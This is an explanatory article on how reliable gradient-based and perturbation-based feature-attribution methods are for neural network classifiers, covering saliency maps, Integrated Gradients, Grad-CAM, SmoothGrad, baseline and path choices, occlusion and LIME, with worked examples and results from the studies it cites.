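# How reliable are gradient-based and perturbation-based explanations of neural network classifiers?

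## What is a feature-attribution explanation, and what would make it reliable?

A neural network classifier is a function that takes in a list of numbers and returns a score for each class. For example, it might score a photograph for a thousand kinds of object, or a film review for just "positive" and "negative". These scores come without an explanation, and the most common way to add one afterwards is feature attribution, a separate procedure that gives each pixel or word a number for how much it contributed to one particular prediction. The result is usually shown as a heat map over the image, or as text with some words shaded darker than others.

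Dozens of feature-attribution methods exist, and since the late 2010s researchers have argued over whether the scores they produce describe the network or only appear to. This debate requires exact definitions because people have used quite different criteria for a "good" explanation.

### From classifier to attribution

An input is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), where d is the input dimension, which is large for images. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. A text classifier first splits a review into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector of, say, 768 values. A review of 200 tokens therefore becomes 153,600 numbers, about as many as the image.

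The classifier f maps these d numbers to C logits, one per class. A logit is a raw score that a final step converts into a probability, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. To explain a prediction, one usually takes only the predicted class's logit, so f(x) is a single number. An attribution is then a vector φ(f, x) of d scores that divides the credit or blame for f(x) among the inputs, in the notation of *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). For an image, this vector has the same shape as the image, and drawing it as a heat map gives a saliency map. For text, one can add up the scores within each token's vector, or score whole words from the start.

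When f is linear, dividing the output among the inputs is easy. If f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂, each input's contribution, counted from zero, is its weight times its value. The division is harder when inputs interact. Sarpong and Commey take f(x) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Compared with the reference point (0, 0), two standard methods give each input half the credit. Compared with (1, 0), one of the same methods gives all the credit to x₂, since only x₂ has changed. Both answers are correct for their own reference point. This reference point is called the baseline, and its values stand for features being absent. Anyone who computes an attribution for a neural network full of interactions has to pick a baseline, knowingly or not.

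The methods fall into two broad families. Gradient-based methods, such as the plain saliency map and Integrated Gradients, compute the scores from derivatives of the logit with respect to the input. Perturbation-based methods, such as LIME, SHAP and occlusion, alter or hide parts of the input and measure how the output changes.

### Who relies on these explanations

Feature attribution was the most common class of method, at 70.6%, in the survey behind *Position* (2026), a paper on the weak foundations of explainability research. But respondents named 16 different techniques within that class, and 44.1% of practitioners did not know how to check whether an explanation was good.

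Clinicians see saliency maps beside the output of image classifiers, on the theory that they will notice when the network has responded to the wrong part of a scan. A 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found attributions in 37 of its studies, or 72.5%. Users mostly liked them, but in one of the more rigorous trials in the review, a saliency map added little to accuracy. The trial's 35 neurosurgeons went from 82.5% diagnostic accuracy to 87.7% when they saw the model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they saw a saliency map as well. Of the decisions surgeons changed because of the map, 31% changed for the worse.

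Engineers use explanation tools mainly for debugging and model development, and data scientists often trust them too much, according to earlier work reviewed in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026). The experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) ran SHAP and LIME on text classifiers that detect hate speech, depression and misinformation, or that match résumés to jobs. Only 4 of 15 said their methods met their goals.

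Lenders have a legal reason to want reliable explanations. A US creditor that refuses someone a loan must state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace how this requirement reaches machine learning. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a relative of SHAP, and the bank later applied for a patent. The US consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but lenders must still give accurate reasons, and a 2026 rule left the notices that state them in place. A credit model has far fewer inputs than an image classifier, but a lender could still give an applicant a harmless-sounding reason when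 the model had in fact used a forbidden one.

### Faithful, stable, plausible

The doctor, the developer and the lender all need the explanation to be true of the model, whether or not it looks sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) established the terms for this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language models that people now cite well beyond that field. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process.

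"Reasoning process" is a vague term for what happens in a function with millions of weights. Shanklin and colleagues replace it with something observable, the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Tests of this can still disagree, because one may treat an attribution as a ranking of features and another as a prediction of how the output will change.

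Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone reruns the method or alters the input slightly. The usual measure for small alterations is max-sensitivity, the largest difference between the attributions for x and for any input y within distance r of x, sup ‖φ(f, y) − φ(f, x)‖. A low value is desirable, but a method that produced the same heat map for every input would score zero. Stability is therefore useful only together with faithfulness, and a faithful explanation has to change where the network's behaviour changes sharply between neighbouring inputs.

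In *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration propose grading medical-imaging explanations on these three properties, which they call consistency, plausibility and fidelity, and on a fourth, usefulness to the reader.

An explanation can be plausible without being at all faithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the maps from several popular methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that traces outlines. The filter uses no network or training data, so it cannot explain any prediction, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps and sometimes marked just the parts of the object that a person would expect to matter. Guided Backpropagation, one of the methods whose maps resembled the filter's output, gave almost the same map after the team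 replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. Its map can therefore show the neat outline of a bird that a viewer hopes to see, whatever the network has learned.

Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from gradients at a late layer of the network, has a milder version of this problem. *CASE* (2025) compared the maps for a network's top two predicted classes on the same photograph. For some networks, the highest-ranked pixels in the two maps were often too similar for a statistical test to tell the maps apart. Such a map may show where the object is, but not why the network scored one label above the other.

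Training a classifier to produce plausible maps can also change the maps more than it changes what the classifier relies on. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto unrelated backgrounds and added a shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner that went with the correct class in up to 95% of training images. They then trained classifiers with an extra penalty on any attribution that fell outside the garment. The share of attribution inside the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the class rose by 1.6 points at most. Training on garments with the background removed raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. In one setting that combined all the training objectives, the classifier came to depend more on the garment,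 yet the maps scored lower on a removal test, which deletes the features an attribution ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. Conversely, a map that marks the coloured square looks wrong but can accurately describe a classifier that depends on the square.

### Why a convincing explanation is not evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg's case against judging faithfulness by eye is short. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Labels made by human annotators fail for a related reason. They record what the model ought to use, and an explanation has to cover mistakes too. If a network labels a cow as a camel because the cow is standing on sand, a faithful map marks the sand, and an annotator who outlines the animal would count that map as an error. (Known answers are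 fine when they are facts about the model, as when a researcher deliberately builds a classifier to depend on one feature.)

They extend the warning to experiments in which people do a task better with explanations than without. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the others, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answers. Better decisions in such an experiment therefore show that plausible explanations tend to accompany correct predictions, not that the explanations are faithful. In court, a plausible but unfaithful explanation could do harm, because a judge who saw one alongside a prediction that a defendant will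 reoffend might take it for the model's actual grounds.

In hospitals, even a helpful correlation between plausibility and accuracy is hard to find. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two X-ray classifiers on data from one American hospital and tested each on 303,768 decisions there, at a second American site and in Hanoi. For every decision they measured how strongly the saliency map concentrated on the chest, a crude proxy for plausibility. At the training hospital this measure separated correct from wrong findings about as well as chance (0.484 and 0.524 for the two models, where chance is 0.5), while the classifier's own confidence reached 0.646 and 0.660. In Hanoi the measure was more informative for one model (0.618), but the relation had the opposite sign to the faint one at the training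 hospital, so an error detector tuned at the training hospital got worse when it used the maps. These results weaken the case for treating a sensible map as reassurance, but they don't prove the maps unfaithful, since a network can respond to the right region and still misread it.

How, then, could anyone test faithfulness? Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they set out without endorsing:

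- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. An explanation method that treats two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. This turns instability into evidence of unfaithfulness.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Only then can a heat map be faithful, and only then does deleting its top features make a fair test.

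Each assumption is more useful for showing that a method is unfaithful than for showing that it is faithful, because a single counterexample disproves faithfulness, while establishing it would require checking a vast number of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg expected counterexamples to keep appearing indefinitely, since an explanation is an approximation that loses information and will therefore deviate from the model somewhere. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and in which regions of the input space. For example, a method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

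*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, for a much newer kind of explanation. But Jacovi and Goldberg left the scale for others to build, and people can excuse a poor explanation as "faithful enough" without saying what it is faithful enough for. No scale is needed to reject a map that stays the same when the network's weights are randomized, because such a map isn't faithful to any degree.

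### Realistic inputs, and the space around them

The assumption that identical predictions mean identical reasoning doesn't specify which inputs the predictions must match on. Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, so that every possible input is a point on a plane. The numbers are readings, in degrees above some set point, from two thermometers in the same room that always agree. All real data then lie on the diagonal line through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2).

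That line is the data manifold, a lower-dimensional set of realistic inputs within the space of all possible inputs. The directions in which an input can move and stay realistic make up the tangent space. At (1, 1), the only such direction is along the diagonal, and a step at right angles to it leaves the manifold. Hiding a feature can also move an input off the manifold. For example, setting the second reading to zero gives (1, 0), a pair that never occurs in this room.

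Suppose three classifiers output "warm" when their score is above zero. Classifier A computes x₁, classifier B computes x₂, and classifier C computes 10x₁ − 9x₂. All three scores are identical on the diagonal, so we can't tell the classifiers apart using real data. Their attributions at (1, 1), weight times value, are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (10, −9). Each attribution accurately describes its classifier. C's looks absurd because C itself counts a warm reading on the second thermometer heavily against "warm".

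The same is true of photographs, on a larger scale. Most settings of an image's 150,528 numbers look like television static, and researchers widely believe that natural images lie near a manifold of far lower dimension. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated the dimension of common image datasets and found it very low compared with the number of pixels. The exact shape of these manifolds is unknown, so Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, built one by generating 1,024-pixel images of handwritten digits from only ten underlying numbers. At any such image, ten independent directions stay on the manifold and the other 1,014 leave it. They measure how much of an attribution lies in the tangent space by dividing the length of its projection onto that space by its full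 length. The result is 1 for an attribution entirely within the tangent space and 0 for one at right angles to it. In the thermometer example, the gradient of A scores 0.71 and the gradient of C scores 0.05.

C is also fragile. At (1, 1) its score is 1 and its answer is "warm". Lowering the first reading by 0.06 and raising the second by 0.06 changes the score to 9.4 − 9.54 = −0.14 and the answer to "cold". The altered point is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the classifier changes its answer. A's answer would change to "cold" only if the first reading fell by a full degree. C's strange attribution and its fragility both come from a pair of large weights with opposite signs that cancel on all real data and nowhere else.

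## What do gradient-based explanations measure?

The thermometer classifiers were easy to explain because a linear function has the same slope everywhere. A neural network's slope changes from one input to the next, and gradient-based methods differ mainly in where they measure the slope and what they multiply it by.

### The gradient is a local slope

The plain gradient attribution gives each input feature the partial derivative of the logit with respect to that feature, φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to draw saliency maps for image classifiers. They argued that the network's score is approximately linear near a given image, f(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the gradient at that image, so the pixels with the largest weights need to change least to move the score most. For each pixel, they kept the largest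 absolute derivative across its three colour values. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses.

The derivative measures how fast the logit would change if a pixel changed by a tiny amount, which is different from how much the pixel contributed. Take f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ at the point (0, 5). The gradient is (3, −1), so it ranks x₁ first, even though x₁ is zero and the whole output of −5 comes from x₂. (Using the logit is also a choice, since adding the same function of the input to every logit changes all the gradients and none of the predictions.)

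Gradient times input, φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, gives the correct scores for this example, (0, −5), and for any linear function without a constant term its scores add up to the output. It also tends to produce sharper pictures, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SmoothGrad* that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, because an edge in the image can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. If black pixels have the value zero, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the ball is the reason for a correct answer.

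Both methods can miss a feature that has a large overall effect if small changes to it barely change the output, a problem called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient and gradient times input both give x a score of 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

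### Integrated Gradients splits up a difference

Integrated Gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the saturated example with baseline 0, the distance is 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the average slope is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

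By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the exact value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the total and adding steps if it is too far from f(x) − f(x′).

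So the gradient and Integrated Gradients can disagree at x = 2 and both be correct. Someone who wants to know whether a slightly different photograph would get a different score needs the local slope, which is zero in this example. A lender explaining why an applicant's score differs from a reference applicant's needs the difference divided among the input features, as Integrated Gradients does.

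Sundararajan and colleagues chose the method by axioms because they could not devise an experiment that separated a bad explanation from a badly behaved network, or from the side effects of altering images. Their main requirements were these:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. A feature that the function ignores gets zero.
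- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however they are built.
- Completeness, as above, and linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- Symmetry: two interchangeable features with equal values, in the input and in the baseline, get equal scores.

The plain gradient violates sensitivity, as the saturated example shows. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and DeepLIFT, which pass shares of the output backwards layer by layer, satisfy sensitivity but violate implementation invariance. Among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line satisfies symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives further sets of axioms that lead to the Integrated Gradients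 formula.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because a rule from economics due to Shapley and Shubik also satisfies the axioms if averaging over several paths is allowed, and it can give different scores. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, which determines the output, while the averaging rule gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". The axioms also don't take into account which inputs are realistic. Thermometer classifiers A and C agree on all real data but not on every possible input, so implementation invariance does not apply to them, and Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) still gives them scores of (1, 0) and (10, −9).

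### Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced Guided Backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) to see what a network without pooling layers had learned. It changes one rule of the backward pass. Most image networks apply the ReLU function, max(0, z), after each layer, which switches a unit off when its input z is negative. The ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at units that are off. Guided Backpropagation also blocks any negative signal (*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2016).

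The gradient of f = 3·max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) at (1, 1) is (3, −1). Guided backpropagation sets the signal of −1 at the second unit to zero, so the scores become (3, 0) and the evidence against the class disappears. These scores are no longer the classifier's derivative, and it's hard to say what they measure. This fits with the method's failure in the randomised-weights test of Adebayo and colleagues.

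Grad-CAM works further up the network. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids A¹, A², …, called feature maps, each recording where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the derivative of the class logit with respect to every cell of a grid and average over the Z cells to get a weight for that pattern:

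αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The saliency map is then max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ), enlarged to the size of the photograph. It amounts to gradient times input at a late layer, with the gradient averaged over positions and negative sums set to zero. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 × 14 cells, so the map can locate a cat but is too coarse to pick out details such as its whiskers.

Grad-CAM gains some dependence on the class. On a photograph of a dog and a cat, Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same picture for both labels, while Grad-CAM highlighted the dog for one label and the cat for the other. When Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest highlighted region, the box or the label was wrong for 56.5% of test images, against 61.1% for the plain gradient. This test measures how well a map locates objects, but a map can be faithful to the classifier without lying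 on the object. They also multiplied the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps to get a sharp, class-specific picture, but its fine detail comes from Guided Backpropagation.

### Why raw gradient maps look noisy

A plain gradient map of a photograph usually looks like scattered dots, denser near the object. Smilkov and colleagues suggested that the network may depend on scattered pixels, in which case the map is accurate, or that the gradient at one point may be a poor summary of the function around it.

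They had some evidence for the second idea. They gradually changed a photograph's pixel values in a random direction, by too little for a person to see, and tracked the derivative for a single pixel. The derivative fluctuated widely, even though the network classified every resulting image correctly.

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) offers an explanation for noisy gradients. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, and the gradient jumps at every border between them. For a plain network with random initial weights, the paper proves that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers. At ten layers the correlation is about 0.001, and the gradient as a function of the input looks like white noise. With skip connections, which add a layer's input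 to its output, the correlation falls much more slowly with depth. The predicted correlation is 0.7 in a 100-layer network with skip connections and suitable rescaling.

It is unclear how much shattering remains after training. Balduzzi and colleagues studied it to explain why deep networks are hard to train. Their theorems cover only the start of training, and they expected shattering to decrease afterwards. Shattering is a plausible cause of noisy maps in a trained classifier, and the fluctuating derivative that Smilkov and colleagues reported is consistent with it, but neither paper shows that it is the main cause.

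The usual remedy is SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the image n times and averages the maps:

φ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They knew of no numerical test they trusted, so they judged the results by eye on 200 images. They also found that training the network with noisy images gave cleaner maps, though those maps explain a different network from the original.

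Sarpong and Commey note that SmoothGrad's average is exactly the gradient of a blurred classifier, whose output at x is the average of f over noisy copies of x. A common variant averages absolute values, and its result isn't the gradient of any blurred classifier. In the saturated example at x = 2, noise with σ = 1 lands on the sloping part about 16% of the time, so SmoothGrad gives 0.16. With σ = 0.5, it gives 0.02. The score depends on the σ the user picks, and neither value is close to the 1 that Integrated Gradients returns.

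Later work makes the same point for images. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies fine detail and perturbing the input suppresses it. Methods that do both, such as SmoothGrad, therefore mainly keep detail within a range of scales that depends on the noise level. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.62% of the noise left in SmoothGrad maps to samples with pixel values outside the valid range.

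The network's architecture also adds noise to gradients. Max-pooling shrinks a grid by keeping only the largest value in each small block. On the backward pass, the position of that value receives the block's entire gradient and its neighbours receive none, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Striding, where a filter skips positions as it moves across the image, has a similar effect. Average-pooling instead spreads the gradient over the block. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much of each gradient lay in such high-frequency patterns in ResNet50, a common image classifier, and found a jump at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy showed the same trend, so training did not cause it. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling made the gradients visibly smoother.

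Their remedy, FORGrad, removes everything above a cut-off frequency from the gradient before computing the explanation. They compared methods with a removal test, the average class probability while inserting the top-ranked pixels first minus the average while deleting them first (higher is better). They also measured instability, the distance between the maps for an image and a slightly noisy copy (lower is better). These are some of their results for ResNet50:

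| Method | Removal score | After filtering | Instability | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | – | 0.31 | – |
| RISE (hides random regions) | 0.41 | – | 0.55 | – |

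In the table, Integrated Gradients, which corrects for saturation, scores a little better than the plain gradient but is no more stable. SmoothGrad is much more stable than the plain gradient, but its removal score is only slightly better until the filter is added. Filtering improves the removal score of all five methods and takes little time. A hundred explanations took about a second with the filtered plain gradient, compared with more than ten minutes with RISE, a perturbation-based method.

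There are reasons to discount these gains. Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off for each method and network to maximise the same removal score they then reported, although on different images. The filter hardly changed a second faithfulness measure, which checks whether the attributions of random sets of pixels match the drop in output when those pixels are blanked. They attribute this to the measure itself, which is higher for random maps with more fine detail. The filter also didn't improve the two variants that use the variance or the square of the noisy gradients. Guided Backpropagation has the best unfiltered score of the five gradient methods in the table, although its maps barely depend on the learned weights, so a high score here can't be strong evidence of faithfulness.

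The checkerboard "noise" that filtering removes is part of the true derivative, not a calculation error. A small change to the image in exactly that pattern would move the logit as the full gradient predicts, while the filtered gradient predicts no change. Muzellec and colleagues found that a filtered gradient predicts the effect of small input changes almost as well as the full one, and concluded that the discarded part carries no information. But filtering gives a better picture of how the network responds to coarse changes and a worse one of how it responds to fine changes.

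The filter helps less with vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and Muzellec and colleagues suspect that a different mechanism is involved. Researchers still use the filter, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) includes FORGrad versions of the gradient methods in its comparison.

### Choosing a baseline

Integrated Gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a pixel that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero no matter how the network uses it. With the usual black baseline, the black ball's pixels again score zero. With a grey baseline, such as the average of the training images, grey pixels score zero instead.

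Sundararajan and colleagues said a baseline should have a near-zero score and contain no signal. They preferred black images to pure noise, which also qualifies, partly because black may give cleaner pictures of edges. For text, they replaced each word with an all-zero vector, which corresponds to no word. They justified this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

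*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) tests saliency methods on two networks that classify the same handwritten digits. The first takes pixels coded from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the second takes them coded from −1 to 0. The networks have the same weights and differ only in the constants of the first layer, which are set in the second network to cancel the shift. If a first-layer unit in the first network computes w·x + b, the matching unit in the second receives x + m, where m is −1 for every pixel, and computes w·(x + m) + (b − w·m), which is the same number. All later values, including the predictions, are therefore identical.

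For a single pixel with weight 3, the first network computes 3x, and the second computes 3x + 3 on the shifted value. Gradient times input gives a white pixel 3 × 1 = 3 in the first network and 3 × 0 = 0 in the second. It gives a black pixel 3 × 0 = 0 in the first and 3 × −1 = −3 in the second, so the credit moves from the pen stroke to the background. The plain gradient is 3 in both networks, and it passed the experiment, as did Guided Backpropagation. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline failed. SmoothGrad passed when the method it averaged passed, and failed otherwise.

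With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients passed, because black moves from 0 to −1 along with the data. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform amount. The black baseline, a uniform image at the lowest pixel value in the data, no longer matched a blank image shifted in the same way, and the checkerboard appeared in the explanation. For gradient times input, they could choose the shift to aim for any picture in the map, and they used a hand-drawn cat.

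They concluded that a reliable method should satisfy a further axiom, input invariance, which requires that a change that doesn't affect the model should not affect its explanations. However, if the user shifts the baseline by the same pattern as the data, Integrated Gradients gives identical scores for both networks, because x − x′ and every gradient along the line stay the same. On this narrower reading, the method is sound and the user has failed to specify what "absent" means in the new coding. I find this the better reading for Integrated Gradients, but the problem remains in practice. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour before passing images to the network, so a user can mistake an all-zero baseline for black when it is in fact the average colour, and will get no error message.

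### Choosing a path

Even with a fixed baseline, the scores depend on the path. For f(x) = x₁x₂, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each input a score of ½. If x₁ moves first and x₂ second, the slope with respect to x₁ is zero throughout its move, because x₂ is still zero, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1. The scores add up to 1 along every path, so completeness is not a reason to prefer one path over another.

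Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey describes several alternatives to a single straight path from a single baseline. Expected Gradients averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data, which removes the blind spot of a single baseline but makes each score relative to a whole population of examples. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. This avoids choosing an arbitrary baseline colour, but the scores no longer add up pixel by pixel.

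Guided Integrated Gradients handles saturation by changing the integration path. Long stretches of the straight line where the model's output is flat contribute little except noise, so the method uses the gradient at each step to route the path around them. It still satisfies completeness but no longer satisfies symmetry, the one axiom that had singled out the straight line.

Another drawback of the straight line is that its early part, near a black image, runs through dim pictures unlike anything in the training data. Training did little to determine the slopes there, but they count towards the score as much as those near the real photograph.

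## What do LIME, SHAP and occlusion measure, and do they repeat?

Perturbation-based methods need only a network's outputs, whereas computing a gradient requires access to its internals. The perturbation-based methods differ in how much of the input they hide at once and in how they combine the results, and these choices can reverse the sign of a score.

### Occlusion hides one part at a time

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square across a photograph and monitoring the classifier's output at each position, to find out whether the network had located the object or was using the surroundings. The score for region i is the drop in the output:

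φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with region i hidden)

Occlusion uses no random numbers, so it gives the same map every time, but the map depends on the size of the occluding square. Selvaraju and colleagues tried six sizes, from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels, and preferred 35 × 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness, which is a judgement about how the map looks.

A two-word review, "not good", is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these scores, where positive means a favourable review:

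| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −0.1 |
| "good" | 0.8 |
| "not good" | −0.6 |

Deleting "not" raises the review's score from −0.6 to 0.8, so occlusion gives "not" a score of −1.4. Deleting "good" raises it to −0.1, so "good" gets −0.5. Both numbers correctly describe the effect of deleting that word. They add up to −1.9, although the review's score is −0.6, because each deletion breaks up the phrase and so the phrase's effect is counted twice.

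Redundant words cause the opposite error. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent" and either one is enough for the top score, deleting one doesn't change the score, so occlusion gives both zero.

### LIME fits a straight-line model to many altered copies

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It hides many parts at once, in random combinations, and then estimates the effect of each part by regression. For a photograph, the widely used software version works like this:

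1. Divide the photograph into d superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. For text, the parts are the distinct words.
2. Make n altered copies. For each copy, flip a coin for every superpixel, and if it lands on "hide", paint the superpixel in its own average colour. Record the result as a mask z, a list of d ones (shown) and zeros (hidden). The default n is 1,000.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
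4. Give each copy a weight that falls as more of the photograph disappears. If s of the d superpixels are hidden, the weight is π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²), where ν is the kernel width, 0.25 by default.
5. Find the coefficients β that minimise Σ π · (f(copy) − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzⱼ)² + λ‖β‖². The last term is a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero.

The coefficient βⱼ is the score of superpixel j, and the user usually sees the five superpixels with the largest positive scores. Ribeiro and colleagues' original version first selects a few features with the Lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fits coefficients for only those features.

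LIME's "local" explanations rely on altered copies of a photograph that aren't very close to the original. An ordinary photograph yields about 60 superpixels, and LIME hides each with probability one half. Only about 3 copies in 1,000 hide fewer than 20 superpixels, so the regression mostly summarises how the classifier responds to photographs with about half their superpixels painted over.

Suppose LIME uses each of the four versions of the review "not good" once, without the ridge penalty. At the default kernel width, the empty review gets a weight of only 0.0003, so the linear fit matches the other three scores almost exactly. The coefficients are −1.40 for "not" and −0.50 for "good", the same as occlusion gives. With a very wide kernel, all four versions count equally and the coefficients are −0.75 and 0.15. The coefficient for "good" changes sign at a width of about 0.79. This calculation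 involves no random sampling, so more samples would not settle which sign is right.

Some classifiers can't be explained by which superpixels are present or absent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a prediction that depends on the colour of the whole image.

### What LIME's coefficients converge to

LIME was introduced without a proof that it gives sensible answers even for simple models. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) gave the first theoretical analysis in *Explaining the Explainer*, for numerical tabular data. When the classifier is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the classifier's gradient, but poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features.

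Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, extended the theory to photographs. They proved that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, and worked out what those values are. With a wide kernel, βⱼ is the classifier's average output over copies that show superpixel j minus its average over copies that hide it. For a linear classifier with weight λᵤ on pixel u, at any kernel width,

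βⱼ = Σ λᵤ · (xᵤ − x̄ᵤ), summed over the pixels u in superpixel j,

where x̄ is the fill-in image. This is also what Integrated Gradients gives for a linear classifier with x̄ as the baseline, added up over the superpixel.

Real networks aren't linear, so Garreau and Mardaoui checked how far the match extends. They compared LIME's top five superpixels with the top five from summed Integrated Gradients on 1,000 photographs, using the Jaccard index (the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in the two lists). The index was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, against about 0.05 for a random choice. For a small network with one hidden layer it was 0.99. An index of 0.35 means the two lists share two or three superpixels out of five, so a user who saw only one of the maps could easily draw different conclusions from a user who saw only the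 other.

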